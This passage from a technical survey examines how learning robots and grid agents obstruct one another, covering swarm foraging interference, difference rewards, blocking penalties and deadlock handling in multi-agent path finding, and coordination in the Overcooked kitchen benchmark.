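Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues tested physical interference on a different task, in which simulated robots sample a tiled floor and vote on whether it is mostly black or mostly white. As the group grew, the accuracy of its decision levelled off if the robots could not get in each other's way, but rose and then fell if they could. This is better evidence that interference causes the decline than a foraging curve alone, because a large foraging team may also run short of items. The decline depends on crowding rather than the number of robots alone. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues treat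 foraging performance as growing almost linearly with team size when the floor area and the supply of items grow too. Most warehouses, however, have a fixed floor area. Related problems in other settings include congestion among thousands of path-finding agents and lower success when more coding agents are added.

### Learning in a narrow tunnel

Most of the robots in these models follow fixed avoidance rules, which leaves open whether robots that learn would do better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained simulated agents to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel on a grid. An agent cannot enter an occupied cell, and it sees only its immediate surroundings. The table shows the pellets delivered per episode under three of the seven training methods they compared. MAPPO is a widely used method with a central critic, and S-MADRL is their own.

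| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-learning | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 35 |
| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 2 |
| S-MADRL | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 110 |

Agents trained by ordinary methods often jammed the tunnel, even when they shared the reward for each pellet equally. S-MADRL adds virtual pheromones, which give nearby agents a fading record of where others have been and what they were doing. For larger teams, it also trains two agents first, then adds the rest one at a time, keeping the earlier agents' policies fixed. This reduces the problem of partners changing while an agent learns. In teams of four and five, the agents came to divide the work unequally. In one five-agent test, two stayed idle while the others fetched pellets.

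A team can avoid the falling half of the curve if its surplus agents stay idle and out of the way, so eight agents can always match the best smaller team. MAPPO therefore delivered only 2 pellets with eight agents because of a failure of learning, not a limit set by the tunnel, since seven agents could have stayed at home while the eighth delivered about 43. The scaling formulas describe teams in which every robot keeps working however crowded the space becomes.

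### Lost time as a reward

A simple robot usually can't count the team's deliveries or see what distant teammates are doing, but it can measure time. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, divide a robot's working day into cycles. Each cycle starts when a collision is imminent. The robot picks a response, such as backing off or heading for the emptiest direction, and spends A seconds on avoidance. It then works undisturbed for P seconds until the next encounter. The Effectiveness Index, or EI, is the share of the cycle that the robot lost:

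EI = A / (A + P).

A lower effectiveness index (EI) is better, despite the name. A robot that spends 4 seconds on avoidance and then works for 16 has an EI of 0.2, because avoidance took 4 of the 20 seconds. Over many encounters, the robot learns which response tends to give the lowest EI.

Kaminka and Douchan prove that, under certain assumptions, robots collect more items when they spend less time avoiding one another. Over a shift of T seconds, n robots have nT seconds between them, and every second not spent on avoidance is productive. If each productive second yields the same number of items on average and running costs depend only on time, the team's result rises linearly as total avoidance time falls. The assumption about yield is reasonable while items are plentiful, but it fails when the robots have nearly emptied the arena, because a robot can then search undisturbed and find nothing.

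However, the proof concerns the whole team's avoidance time, while EI measures only the individual robot's. Kaminka and Douchan describe what can go wrong at the entrance to home, where some robots are trying to get in with their items while others are trying to get out. Those outside should back off, but backing off lengthens their avoidance time. A robot that minimises its own EI therefore learns to push forward, and the robots inside can't leave. The robots share a goal, but each one's reward omits the delay it causes the others.

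### Difference rewards

A difference reward with the robot's absence as the default puts that delay back in. Let G be the team's result, s<sub>i</sub> the action of robot i, s<sub>−i</sub> the actions of all the others, and ∅ the absence of robot i. Then

D<sub>i</sub> = G(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>) − G(∅, s<sub>−i</sub>).

Suppose a team collects 20 items with robot i, which collects 3 of them, and would collect 22 without it. The robot's own score is +3, but its difference reward is 20 − 22 = −2. Its teammates collect 17 items instead of 22. Under the earlier definition of obstruction, with absence as the baseline, the robot reduces its teammates' total by 5 items, and its own 3 offset only part of that loss.

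This reward steers the robot towards the team's interest because the second term does not depend on what robot i does. If i changes its action while the others keep theirs, D<sub>i</sub> and G change by the same amount. Suppose robot i starts waiting outside the entrance until it is clear. Its own score drops from 3 items to 2, but the team's total rises to 21, so its difference reward rises from −2 to −1.

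The comparison is limited because it changes only one robot at a time. In the 30-robot team from the scaling table, every robot has a difference reward of about −0.08, so any one of them would help by leaving, but the team would collect nothing if they all left. Robots that each maximise a difference reward can also get stuck at a poor equilibrium, as the agents in the climbing game did.

### Estimating the delay to others

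Kaminka and Douchan apply the same subtraction to lost time. They add up the EI of every robot in the team and define the Aligned Effectiveness Index, or AEI, as

AEI<sub>i</sub> = EI<sub>total</sub>(with i) − EI<sub>total</sub>(without i).

Again lower is better. Robot i can't observe either total, so in practice it uses an approximation:

AEI<sub>i</sub> ≈ (A<sub>i</sub> + m × d) / (A<sub>i</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>).

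Here m is the number of robots affected, which robot i can estimate by counting the robots nearby, and d is the avoidance time i adds for each of them. When d = 0, the formula reduces to EI. Robot i cannot measure d directly, because d compares what happened to the neighbours with what would have happened if i had not been there, and i can observe at most the first of these. Kaminka and Douchan therefore propose several approximations of d based on the robot's own record. The robot can assume that each neighbour lost as much time as it did, or it can use its own average avoidance time over all past encounters. It can also calculate its average avoidance time for each type of response and take the lowest, highest or mean of these averages.

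The choice of stand-in for the time neighbours lose can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose a robot at a crowded entrance has three others nearby and can push in or back off. If it pushes in, it loses 2 seconds and then works for 8 before its next encounter. If it backs off, it loses 9 seconds and then works for 21. Each neighbour actually loses 5 seconds when the robot pushes in and none when it backs off.

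| Assumed delay to each neighbour | Score for pushing in | Score for backing off | Action the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain EI) | 0.2 | 0.3 | Push in |
| Same as the robot's own lost time | 0.8 | 1.2 | Push in |
| Lowest average over its actions, 2 seconds | 0.8 | 0.5 | Back off |
| Highest average over its actions, 9 seconds | 2.9 | 1.2 | Back off |
| True delay | 1.7 | 0.3 | Back off |

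Assuming that the neighbours lose as much as the robot does makes matters worse, because the robot loses most by giving way. The lowest and highest averages lead to the right choice only because pushing in happens to bring the next encounter sooner. Each average assigns the same delay to both actions, so it only penalises frequent encounters and doesn't reflect who is being delayed. If both cycles had lasted equally long, the robot would have learned to push in, as it does under plain EI.

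A robot may also fail to notice an encounter. Kaminka and Douchan regard this as a mild problem, since a robot that does not notice a collision presumably loses little from it, but the other robot may lose a lot. The robot parked in the warehouse aisle spends no time on avoidance while its teammate makes a 12-step detour, so a reward based on the parked robot's own time gives it no reason to move.

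Their guarantees apply to the exact AEI, in a model where every collision involves all the robots at once and earlier collisions do not affect later ones. Real collisions satisfy neither condition, so experiments are needed to show whether the approximations work.

### Tests with simulated and physical robots

Kaminka and Douchan ran some of their tests in Alphabet Soup, an order-picking simulator by engineers at the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, in which robots carry buckets of letters to stations that assemble words. In one test, each of 20 robots responded to an encounter by moving in the emptiest direction for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. The team placed the most letters when roughly 30% to 50% of the responses were short. It did worst when all responses were the same length, possibly because two robots that make the same move at the same time are likely to meet again. Robots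 that learned from plain EI also arrived at a mixture, and they did better than comparable teams with a fixed mixture.

The approximations of AEI gave less consistent results. Plain EI did better than every estimate of the delay to others with ordinary Q-learning, but the lowest-average estimate did best with a variant that gives more weight to longer cycles. In these tests, the benefit of correcting for the delay to others therefore depended on both the learning algorithm and the estimate.

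The researchers also ran one-hour trials with small physical robots on a tabletop of 150 by 80 centimetres. With four robots, the team did best when every robot always used the shorter of two avoidance moves. With eight robots on the same table, mixed teams did best, and in one comparison robots learning from EI reached a roughly even mixture. Crowding changed which behaviour was best, but the trials covered only two team sizes on one table, so the level of crowding at which this happens remains unclear.

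Kaminka (2025), in *Swarms can be rational*, sets out a version of the difference reward that each robot can calculate from internal measurements. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, use it in place of AEI. In the notation used here it is

Δ<sub>i</sub> = βP<sub>i</sub> − αA<sub>i</sub> − (n − 1)(α + β)Ā,

where β is the gain from a productive second, α the cost of a second of avoidance, n the number of robots and Ā an estimate of the time each of the others loses. A second lost by a teammate counts α + β, because the teammate pays the cost and also misses the gain. Unlike EI and AEI, this reward is better when it is higher.

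Shtossel and Kaminka mainly wanted to make learning fit into very little memory, since popular swarm robots have between 2 and 192 kilobytes. If a robot has eight sensors that each report whether another robot is close, a single learner would need 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 states to cover every combination of readings. They instead gave each sensor its own small learner with two states, clear or blocked, which makes 16 states in all. Each learner recommends a direction, and a fixed procedure combines the eight recommendations into one move.

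The simulations used teams of 4 to 36 robots in three arenas of 1.5 square metres, with 20 random starting arrangements for each test. After the learning robots had trained for twelve simulated hours, the researchers counted the items collected in 20 minutes. With home in the centre, all methods, including one that chose avoidance moves at random, did about equally well with up to twelve robots. From 28 robots upwards, the learner with 256 states had an advantage, while the modular learner did about as well as a standard non-learning avoidance rule. With home in a corner, every method did worse, by a factor of up to about 2.5, and the 256-state learner did worse than even random moves when the arena was not crowded. Having two homes reduced crowding and raised the number of items collected, but the modular learner had difficulty matching the standard rule in that arena.

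Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the difference reward with a selfish one, P<sub>i</sub> − A<sub>i</sub>, which ignores the time that other robots lose. The learner with 256 states did much worse, as the theory suggests. The modular learner did as well as before, which Shtossel and Kaminka cannot explain. Its results are therefore poor evidence that the difference reward is what keeps robots from delaying each other.

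## Simulated path finding: agents that block corridors and goals

Aina and Ha's tunnel had one bottleneck and at most eight agents. Researchers study the same problem on larger maps under the name multi-agent path finding. Each agent on a grid has to reach its own goal without colliding with the others. At each time step, an agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two agents may not enter the same cell, and two neighbouring agents may not swap places.

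In the one-off version, each agent has a single goal, and a run succeeds if all the agents stand on their goals at the same moment before time runs out. An agent that arrives early usually stays on the grid, where it is an obstacle to the others. In the lifelong version, an agent gets a new goal each time it reaches one, as in a warehouse where orders keep coming in.

Researchers score one-off runs mainly by success rate, the share of runs in which every agent arrives, so one blocked agent makes the whole run a failure. *ALPHA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned path finder with 128 agents on room-like maps of 40 by 40 cells. On average 74% of the agents reached their goals, but all of them did in only 7% of runs. For lifelong runs the main measure is throughput, the number of goals reached per time step. Some studies also report delay, the number of steps an agent takes beyond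 its shortest path. Deadlocks are harder to count because a program has to distinguish a permanent standstill from a long wait.

### Why agents park in the way

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) trained agents that each run a copy of the same policy and see only a 10-by-10-cell window. An agent lost 0.3 points for each move and 0.5 for each step it stood still away from its goal, but nothing for resting on the goal. Every agent also received 20 points when the whole team had arrived.

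When Sartoretti and colleagues trained agents in a purely selfish way, the agents learned to go to their goals as fast as possible and stay there, even when stepping aside would have let a teammate through, ended the run sooner and raised everyone's reward. Stepping aside lowers an agent's reward immediately, whereas the benefit comes later and only if the teammate uses the gap. The agent may not even see the teammate it is blocking. The researchers briefly tried giving a joint reward to agents within sight of each other, but it made no noticeable difference.

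They then added a blocking penalty of −2 for an agent that stays on its goal while keeping another agent from reaching its own. The training program computes an agent's shortest route around all the others where they currently stand. It then removes one of those agents and recomputes the route. If the route becomes more than 10 steps shorter, or exists only after the removal, the removed agent counts as blocking. This test uses the earlier definition of obstruction, with absence as the baseline, and adds a threshold. The researchers chose 10 steps to match the agents' field of view, since an agent can't judge a detour it can't see.

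*SCRIMP* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) kept the 10-step test and reduced the penalty to −1. Its agents see only the eight cells around them but exchange messages with the whole team. *ALPHA*, by He and colleagues, kept the comparison of routes with and without the agent, but made the threshold adjustable and multiplied the penalty by the number of agents blocked, so an agent that shuts three teammates into a room loses 3 points per step. *ALPHA* also penalises any agent that stands still in the way, whether or not it is on its goal. It removed PRIMAL's extra penalty for standing still, because agents that move about needlessly on maps full of doorways and corridors are likely to block one.

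There is little evidence that the penalty itself helps. Sartoretti and colleagues trained a version without it, and that version took longer to bring all the agents to their goals. Leaving out the planner's demonstrations or the crowded training maps had the same effect. The SCRIMP and ALPHA experiments tested other components but always kept the penalty.

### When giving way pays

Suppose an agent in ALPHA is resting on its goal, next to a free cell. To let a teammate pass, it leaves, waits one step and returns, which loses it 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points under the published rewards. It can't return sooner, because ALPHA's training rules stop agents from stepping straight back into the cell they have just left. If it stays, it loses 1 point for each step that it blocks one teammate. The agent therefore has an incentive to give way even if it would block the teammate for only one step, but in that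 case the difference is only 0.1 points.

More generally, if the nearest passing place is d cells away and the agent has to wait there for w steps, the penalty for giving way is 0.3 × (2d + w). The penalty for staying is b × k, where b is the number of blocked teammates and k is the number of steps for which the agent blocks them. The table assumes that the agent counts only its own points and does not discount later ones.

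| Situation | Cost of giving way | Cost of staying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teammate blocked for 1 step, free cell next to the goal | 0.9 | 1 | Give way |
| The same, but the agent must wait 2 steps | 1.2 | 1 | Stay |
| Two teammates blocked for 1 step, agent waits 2 steps | 1.2 | 2 | Give way |
| One teammate blocked for 5 steps, passing place 4 cells away | 2.7 | 5 | Give way |
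| One teammate has a detour of 10 extra steps, threshold of 10 | 0.9 | 0 | Stay |

In the last row, the parked agent costs its teammate 10 × 0.3 = 3 points and loses nothing itself.

The penalty also depends on how the blocked teammate reacts. In the aisle example, the second robot's route is 16 steps long instead of 4. The difference of 12 exceeds the threshold, so the parked robot loses 1 point. If the second robot immediately starts on the detour, after one step it has 15 steps left by that route and 5 through the aisle. The difference is then 10 and the penalty stops, so the parked robot loses only 1 point, although its teammate loses 3.6 points from the delay.

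A one-lane aisle has no free cell beside the goal. If the nearest passing place is two cells away, the parked robot loses at least 1.5 points by giving way. When the second robot goes round, the parked robot does better by staying, although the team would do better if it moved. When the second robot waits at the mouth of the aisle, the parked robot loses another point every step, so it soon loses more by staying than by moving. An agent trained on these rewards therefore learns to yield to a partner that waits, but not to one that goes round.

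Two agents parked one behind the other in the same corridor can both avoid the penalty, because removing either one leaves the other in the way and doesn't shorten the teammate's route. Difference rewards have the same limitation.

### Detecting and breaking deadlocks

A penalty for parking does little to help two agents that meet head-on in a corridor before either has reached its goal. SCRIMP deals with such conflicts one move at a time. When two agents choose moves that would collide, it picks one at random to go ahead, and the other chooses again. The random choice favours the move with the better predicted result for the team. It also favours the agent further from its goal, because the closer agent might otherwise move onto its own goal and block the other.

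Suppose one agent is 6 cells from its goal and the other is 1 cell from its own. If the predicted team results are equal and distance has a weight of 1, the more distant agent has about a 67% chance of going first. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this method with 128 agents on crowded maps. Success rates were lower when both agents stopped, and when the program drew the winner without weighting.

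More recent systems let a learned policy run until it gets stuck and then use a conventional planner, a program that searches for compatible paths. *PC2P* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this on a grid. It marks an agent as deadlocked if the agent has not reached its goal and its last four positions show that it is either standing still or moving back and forth between two cells, the simplest form of livelock.

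The program then checks the agent's neighbours. If all of them are also deadlocked or already resting on their goals, it treats them as one group, cuts out a small map around them and has an expert planner move the group before the learned policy takes over again. This grouping rule helps distinguish a deadlock from an ordinary queue, in which at least one neighbour is usually still moving. But the position test misses longer patterns, such as an agent circling a block of four cells or waiting one step between sidesteps.

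Li and colleagues report that PC2P outperformed other distributed path finders across varied maps, and that each component contributed. PC2P has no blocking penalty. Agents receive a small penalty for each step and a larger one for collisions, and the planner handles the remaining jams.

Robots in Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, move through continuous space instead of from cell to cell. Each robot follows a list of waypoints while a learned policy steers it around its neighbours. Any of three signs of trouble triggers the planner:

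- The robot and a neighbour have both slowed down, and the neighbour is making no progress towards its target.
- The robot has not reached its next waypoint within a set time.
- The robot and another robot are each other's most urgent collision risk.

The program then draws a small grid around the robots involved and plans a short sequence of closely spaced waypoints for each. These robots follow the waypoints using the same learned policy, while the others carry on as before. On dense benchmarks, this raised the task completion rate from low to almost complete, with far fewer deadlocks and collisions. The number of planner calls would not be a good count of deadlocks, because the collision-risk trigger can fire before any robot has stopped.

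In both systems, the high success rate comes from combining the learned policies with a planner, because agents following the learned policies still get stuck and need the planner to free them. This is a reasonable design for a warehouse, but it does not show that the agents have learned not to obstruct each other. It also requires enough room in the local map to reorder the agents, which a long dead-end corridor may not provide.

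### Congestion with 10,000 agents

In the lifelong setting, an agent receives a new goal each time it reaches one, so there is no longer a reward for resting on a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (October 2026) trained a policy with no blocking penalty and no demonstrations. The only task reward was the number of goals all agents together reached in each step.

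One neural network processes the entire map at every step and gives each cell a score for waiting there and for moving in each direction. Each agent combines these scores with the short routes to its own goal and looks four steps ahead. An allocation procedure then makes agents less likely to choose cells that many others would also choose. Because a central program computes all the probabilities, the method is close to the single planner that makes shared-reward games easy in theory, so it does not show that separately trained agents would coordinate as well.

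Choe trained on small maps with at most 160 agents and tested with 10,000 on six larger maps: a warehouse, a sorting centre, Berlin, Paris and two maps with random obstacles. In a control test without the learned scores, the allocation procedure still ran, but agents favoured their shortest routes, which was enough to jam the warehouse. Throughput there fell from 42.31 goals per step to 0.28, and 92% of the agents never reached a goal.

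Looking further ahead also changed how agents used narrow passages. In a smaller warehouse with 400 agents, those that looked only one step ahead entered passages from both ends and turned back when they met. In 12.3% of exits from passages, the agent left the way it had come in. With four steps of lookahead, this share was 7.1%, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. Traffic in the passage that Choe illustrates had become almost entirely one-way. Choe suggests that longer lookahead helps this convention form.

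Agents did worse on the city maps. Choe divided the number of goals each agent reached by the number it could have reached on an empty map. This ratio averaged 94% in the warehouse, 62% in Berlin and 65% in Paris. The loss was also uneven across agents. In Berlin, 0.63% of agents, or about 63 per run, reached no goal in 2,500 steps. Most of these agents kept moving, so a detector that looks only for stationary agents would miss them.

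Longer runs revealed a more serious problem, congestion that never cleared. Choe trained three copies of the policy that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Over 10,000 steps on the city maps, some copies kept up their throughput while others became permanently congested, especially in Paris. In Paris, average throughput was 33.79 goals per step in runs of 2,500 steps but 23.43 in runs of 10,000. The jams formed in the right part of the Paris map and the lower-left corner of the Berlin map, which Choe interprets as large cul-de-sacs that traffic must leave the way it entered.

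Two changes reduced the congestion. The first let agents choose again when the simulator cancelled their move because of a conflict. This raised average throughput over the long runs from 23.43 to 26.01 in Paris and from 32.38 to 33.40 in Berlin, but some jams remained. Choe then also retrained the policies with smaller learning steps towards the end of training. With both changes, all three copies kept up their throughput in every test on both cities. Three seeds are few, though, and the result doesn't explain why some of the original copies jammed. A designer who had tested only a copy that didn't jam, or stopped after 2,500 steps, would have missed the problem.

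Extreme crowding remains difficult. On a warehouse map of 33 by 57 cells, the best throughput fell from 9.66 goals per step with 700 agents to 3.94 with 1,000. The interference models describe the same rise and fall. Choe attributes it to competition for cells, which links agents into groups. The largest group averaged about 4 agents in training, but 3,641 on a large random map with 20,000 agents. The allocation procedure cannot resolve so many linked choices in the time it has.

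### Planners without learning

There is less reason to teach robots to give way if a conventional planner can move them without jams, but the early comparisons don't settle this. PRIMAL, SCRIMP and ALPHA were compared with ODrM*, a central search-based planner that also supplied the demonstrations for their training. In a small, dense world, PRIMAL struggled with more than 8 agents, while ODrM* could handle up to 64. The later systems did better, as these success rates show.

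| Learned system and map | Agents | Learned system | ODrM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIMP, 10 × 10, 30% obstacles | 8 | 97% | 100% |
| SCRIMP, 30 × 30, 30% obstacles | 32 | 96% | 97% |
| SCRIMP, 40 × 40, 30% obstacles | 128 | 58% | 20% |
| ALPHA, 40 × 40, rooms | 64 | 60% | 32% |
| ALPHA, 60 × 60, rooms | 64 | 67% | 72% |

ODrM* had five minutes per problem in the SCRIMP tests, so its 20% result reflects the time limit as well as the difficulty of the maps. It is also an old planner, and planners have improved a great deal since.

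*Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) presents LLLG, a planner that replans at every step. It gives each agent a short suggested path that avoids predicted crowding, and it breaks ties by estimating how much a move would hinder nearby agents. On one map with bottlenecks, LLLG achieved 81% more throughput than an established planner, RHCR, in 4% of the time. On a large warehouse map, it planned for 10,000 agents in under a second per step. It had trouble with long corridors one cell wide, where an agent has to allow for oncoming traffic that is still beyond the planner's horizon. The paper does not compare LLLG with learned methods, so its results do not show which approach is better.

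Choe ran both kinds on the same maps and machine. The table gives goals reached per step with 10,000 agents. WPPL plans 15 steps ahead and keeps improving the plan, TrafficFlow adds routes that avoid congestion, and PIBT decides one step at a time by priority rules.

| Method | Warehouse | Sorting centre | Berlin | Paris | Random, 10% obstacles | Random, 20% obstacles | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
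| Choe's learned policy | 42.31 | 44.20 | 32.99 | 33.17 | 54.19 | 47.52 | 6–9 |
| WPPL | 42.79 | 44.25 | 19.86 | 22.23 | 53.45 | 34.28 | 1,187–1,809 |
| LLLG | 17.57 | 42.33 | 19.53 | 20.28 | 54.80 | 45.90 | 1,471–2,117 |
| TrafficFlow | 27.45 | 36.98 | 27.12 | 27.10 | 46.94 | 39.62 | 199–369 |
| PIBT | 19.07 | 32.48 | 14.92 | 15.39 | 46.52 | 30.19 | 7 |

A planner beat the learned policy on three of the six maps, but by about 1% at most, and it took more than a hundred times as long. On the city maps, the learned policy beat the best planner by more than 20%, though these were the shorter runs, which ended before the Paris jams had their full effect. Part of the speed difference is due to hardware, since the learned policy ran on a GPU and the planners ran on a CPU.

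Planners still perform better on small maps. With 8 to 64 agents, Choe's policy reached 95% to 99% of RHCR's throughput. With 600 agents on a map of 64 by 64 cells, WPPL and LLLG both slightly outperformed Choe's policy, while RHCR almost stopped. Müller compared learned and rule-based deadlock handling for warehouse robots and likewise found that learning did better in complex, congested layouts. Where robots had plenty of room, rules remained competitive because they needed less computing.

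The objection therefore holds for small fleets and for operators who can wait a second or more for each move, but it is out of date as a general claim about large fleets. However, the learned policy that matches the planners is centrally computed, so the comparison is little evidence for agents that learn and act separately.

### What the grids leave out

Grid agents turn instantly, and all move at the same moment. When two agents in Choe's simulator choose the same cell, the program cancels at least one of the moves, and any agent whose move is cancelled waits for a step. A real collision can damage goods or close an aisle, so throughput on a grid doesn't measure some of the most expensive consequences of obstruction.

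Trials with physical robots have been too small to fill this gap. Sartoretti and colleagues combined two real robots with two or three simulated ones, and He and colleagues used three robots in an arena about 3 metres across. They show that robots can follow the learned policies, but so few robots cannot produce the jams that form among thousands.

The maps are also fixed and known in advance. Choe's program needs 17 to 29 seconds to prepare its route tables for a large map, and a fallen shelf would make them wrong. The training maps matter too. A policy that Choe trained only on warehouse and sorting layouts reached 7.22 goals per step on the Berlin map, compared with about 33 for the policy trained on street maps and other irregular layouts.

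All the agents in a run follow the same policy, so these tests are a form of self-play. A robot from another manufacturer or a person with a trolley might behave differently, for example by entering a one-way passage from the other end.

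## Shared-kitchen experiments with artificial and human partners

To test learned agents with unfamiliar partners, including people, researchers mostly use Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game in 2019.

Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, fetch a plate, collect the soup and carry it to a serving point. At each step, a cook moves one cell, stays put or uses whatever it is facing, and it has no action for talking. Both receive 20 points for each soup, whoever delivers it. As in path finding, cooks cannot share a cell or swap places, and one that tries to enter an occupied cell stays where it is.

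### What the kitchens test

Most studies use five standard layouts.

| Layout | Arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room where both cooks can reach everything | Moving around each other |
| Coordination Ring | A ring of floor one cell wide around a central counter | Going round in the same direction |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a long counter | Direction of travel, and whether to pass items across the counter |
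| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither with everything needed for a soup | Dividing the work and handing items over |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas with the same equipment at different distances | Giving each cook the work it can do fastest |

The first three layouts test whether the cooks can get past each other, and the last two mainly test how they divide the work. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes Forced Coordination as a test of how agents resolve their dependence on each other, and adds versions with three cooks.

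Coordination Ring, a loop of eight floor cells, is the layout most like the warehouse aisle. If one cook stops, a partner moving between the cells on either side of that cook needs six steps instead of two. If the cooks travel in opposite directions, they meet, and one has to turn back.

### Failures in trained teams

In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained agents on long sequences of computer-generated kitchens. They repeatedly saw three failures across layouts and training methods.

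Two cooks can fail to work together in three ways. In the first, both crowd around one pot and wait for it to finish, while a second pot stands empty or already holds a finished soup. In the second, deadlock, one cook is trying to put an onion in a pot, but the other is standing in the cell it needs and does not or cannot step aside. They stay stuck until one happens to make a random move or the episode ends. Deadlock is more likely in narrow kitchens. In the third, one cook does all the work while the other wanders about. Once a solo routine earns a good reward, the second cook has little incentive to learn a useful job.

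Tomilin and colleagues did not count how often each failure occurred. Only the first two failures are clearly obstruction as defined earlier. When one cook does everything, the team loses a worker, but the active cook still delivers as much as it would in an empty kitchen, provided its idle partner stays out of the way.

The shared reward may contribute to the crowding. When the researchers rewarded each cook only for its own actions, performance was slightly lower on average, but in some kitchens the cooks found a better solution in which each used its own onion pile and pot.

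They also varied the number of cooks. The scores below are relative to an estimate of what one perfect cook could deliver, so 1.61 means 61% more soup than that estimate. Forgetting measures how much of their earlier performance the agents lost on kitchens they had already learned, with 0 meaning none.

| Cooks | Small kitchens, score | Small kitchens, forgetting | Medium kitchens, score | Medium kitchens, forgetting |
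|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

Adding cooks first raises the score and then lowers it, as in the foraging models, and five cooks in a small kitchen deliver slightly less than one cook does. Crowding does not explain all of the decline. In the medium kitchens, the score drops sharply from three cooks to four, but forgetting also jumps, so the drop is weak evidence of crowding. The small kitchens provide better evidence, because the score falls from 1.49 to 1.27 while forgetting hardly changes. Even there, Tomilin and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the difficulty of learning alongside more partners who are all changing at once.

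Keeping cooks physically apart does not solve the problem. In generated kitchens where the cooks could not reach each other and had to pass items across counters, the score for two cooks barely changed in small kitchens but fell from 1.13 to 0.82 in large ones. In some large kitchens, the cooks never established a working hand-off.

### Familiar partners and strangers

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, ran each method ten times with different random seeds. They tested each cook in self-play and in cross-play with partners from other runs of the same method. The table gives average points per episode as "self-play / cross-play". Fictitious co-play is an older method that trains a cook with partners saved at several stages of other training runs.

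| Layout | Independent learners | Fictitious co-play | State-blocked coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 500 / 493 |

On Coordination Ring, independent learners deliver about 14 soups with a familiar partner and 2 with an unfamiliar one, probably because they have learned different conventions for which way to circle the kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines what separately trained cooks do when holding an onion in the bottom left corner of this kitchen. Some go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others go right, which starts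 an anticlockwise one. As in the matrix games, self-play hides this mismatch, but an unfamiliar partner may come the other way and block the cook's path.

The scores alone don't prove that the cooks blocked each other, though. Independent learners lose an even larger share of their points on Forced Coordination, where they cannot collide. There the loss must come from failed hand-offs, such as one cook waiting at a counter for a plate its partner never puts there.

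The gap between scores with familiar partners and with strangers can also mislead. Fictitious co-play has a gap of only 7 points on Coordination Ring, partly because its agents score poorly with everyone. Kang and colleagues report the gap as an absolute value, which hides that these agents did slightly better with strangers than with familiar partners.

### Training with partners that avoid certain states

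State-blocked coordination, or SBC, prepares a cook for strangers by giving it practice partners with varied habits. A state here is a snapshot of the whole kitchen, including where the cooks are, what they are carrying and what is in the pots. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks one or more states that the cooks have visited before and marks them as blocked.
2. A practice partner, which knows which states are blocked, trains with a copy of itself and loses points for coming near them.
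3. The main cook trains in the ordinary game, with either a copy of itself or the practice partner, each equally likely. It gets the normal reward and does not know which states are blocked.
4. The program updates its estimate of how much harm blocking each state does, and uses this when it picks the next ones.

The practice partner can still enter a blocked state, but the penalty changes its route. For example, if the blocked state has a cook with an onion in the upper part of the ring, a partner that used to go clockwise may learn to go anticlockwise. The main cook then has to learn to work with both habits. In path finding, by contrast, blocking penalties teach an agent to clear the way.

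For a new state s′, the practice partner's reward is

r′ = r − α × Σ 1 / (distance between s′ and each blocked state + ε),

where r is the normal reward, α sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The distance is between the neural network's internal descriptions of the two states. With α = 0.1 and one blocked state, being at a distance of 0.5 costs about 0.2 points per step and being at a distance of 5 costs about 0.02.

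Some states are a poor choice because no soup is possible without them. A partner that avoids picking up plates is varied but useless. The program therefore estimates the value gap ΔV, the difference between the return the cooks can expect from the start of a normal game and the return they can expect with that state blocked. It chooses states with probability proportional to

e<sup>−β × ΔV</sup>,

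where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose one candidate has a value gap of 0.2 and another a gap of 3. At the start, both are equally likely. By the end, the program picks the first about 94% of the time.

Kang and colleagues also trained the cook to predict its partner's next action, and they made partners occasionally act at random. They removed or changed parts of the method one at a time and measured cross-play scores to see which parts mattered.

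| Version | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Average of five layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 168 | 316 | 279 |
| Blocked states chosen at random | 119 | 257 | 239 |
| No prediction of the partner's actions | 142 | 193 | 226 |
| Penalty only for reaching the exact blocked state | 123 | 208 | 223 |
| No training with copies of itself | 69 | 40 | 145 |
| No training with blocked-state partners | 38 | 98 | 126 |

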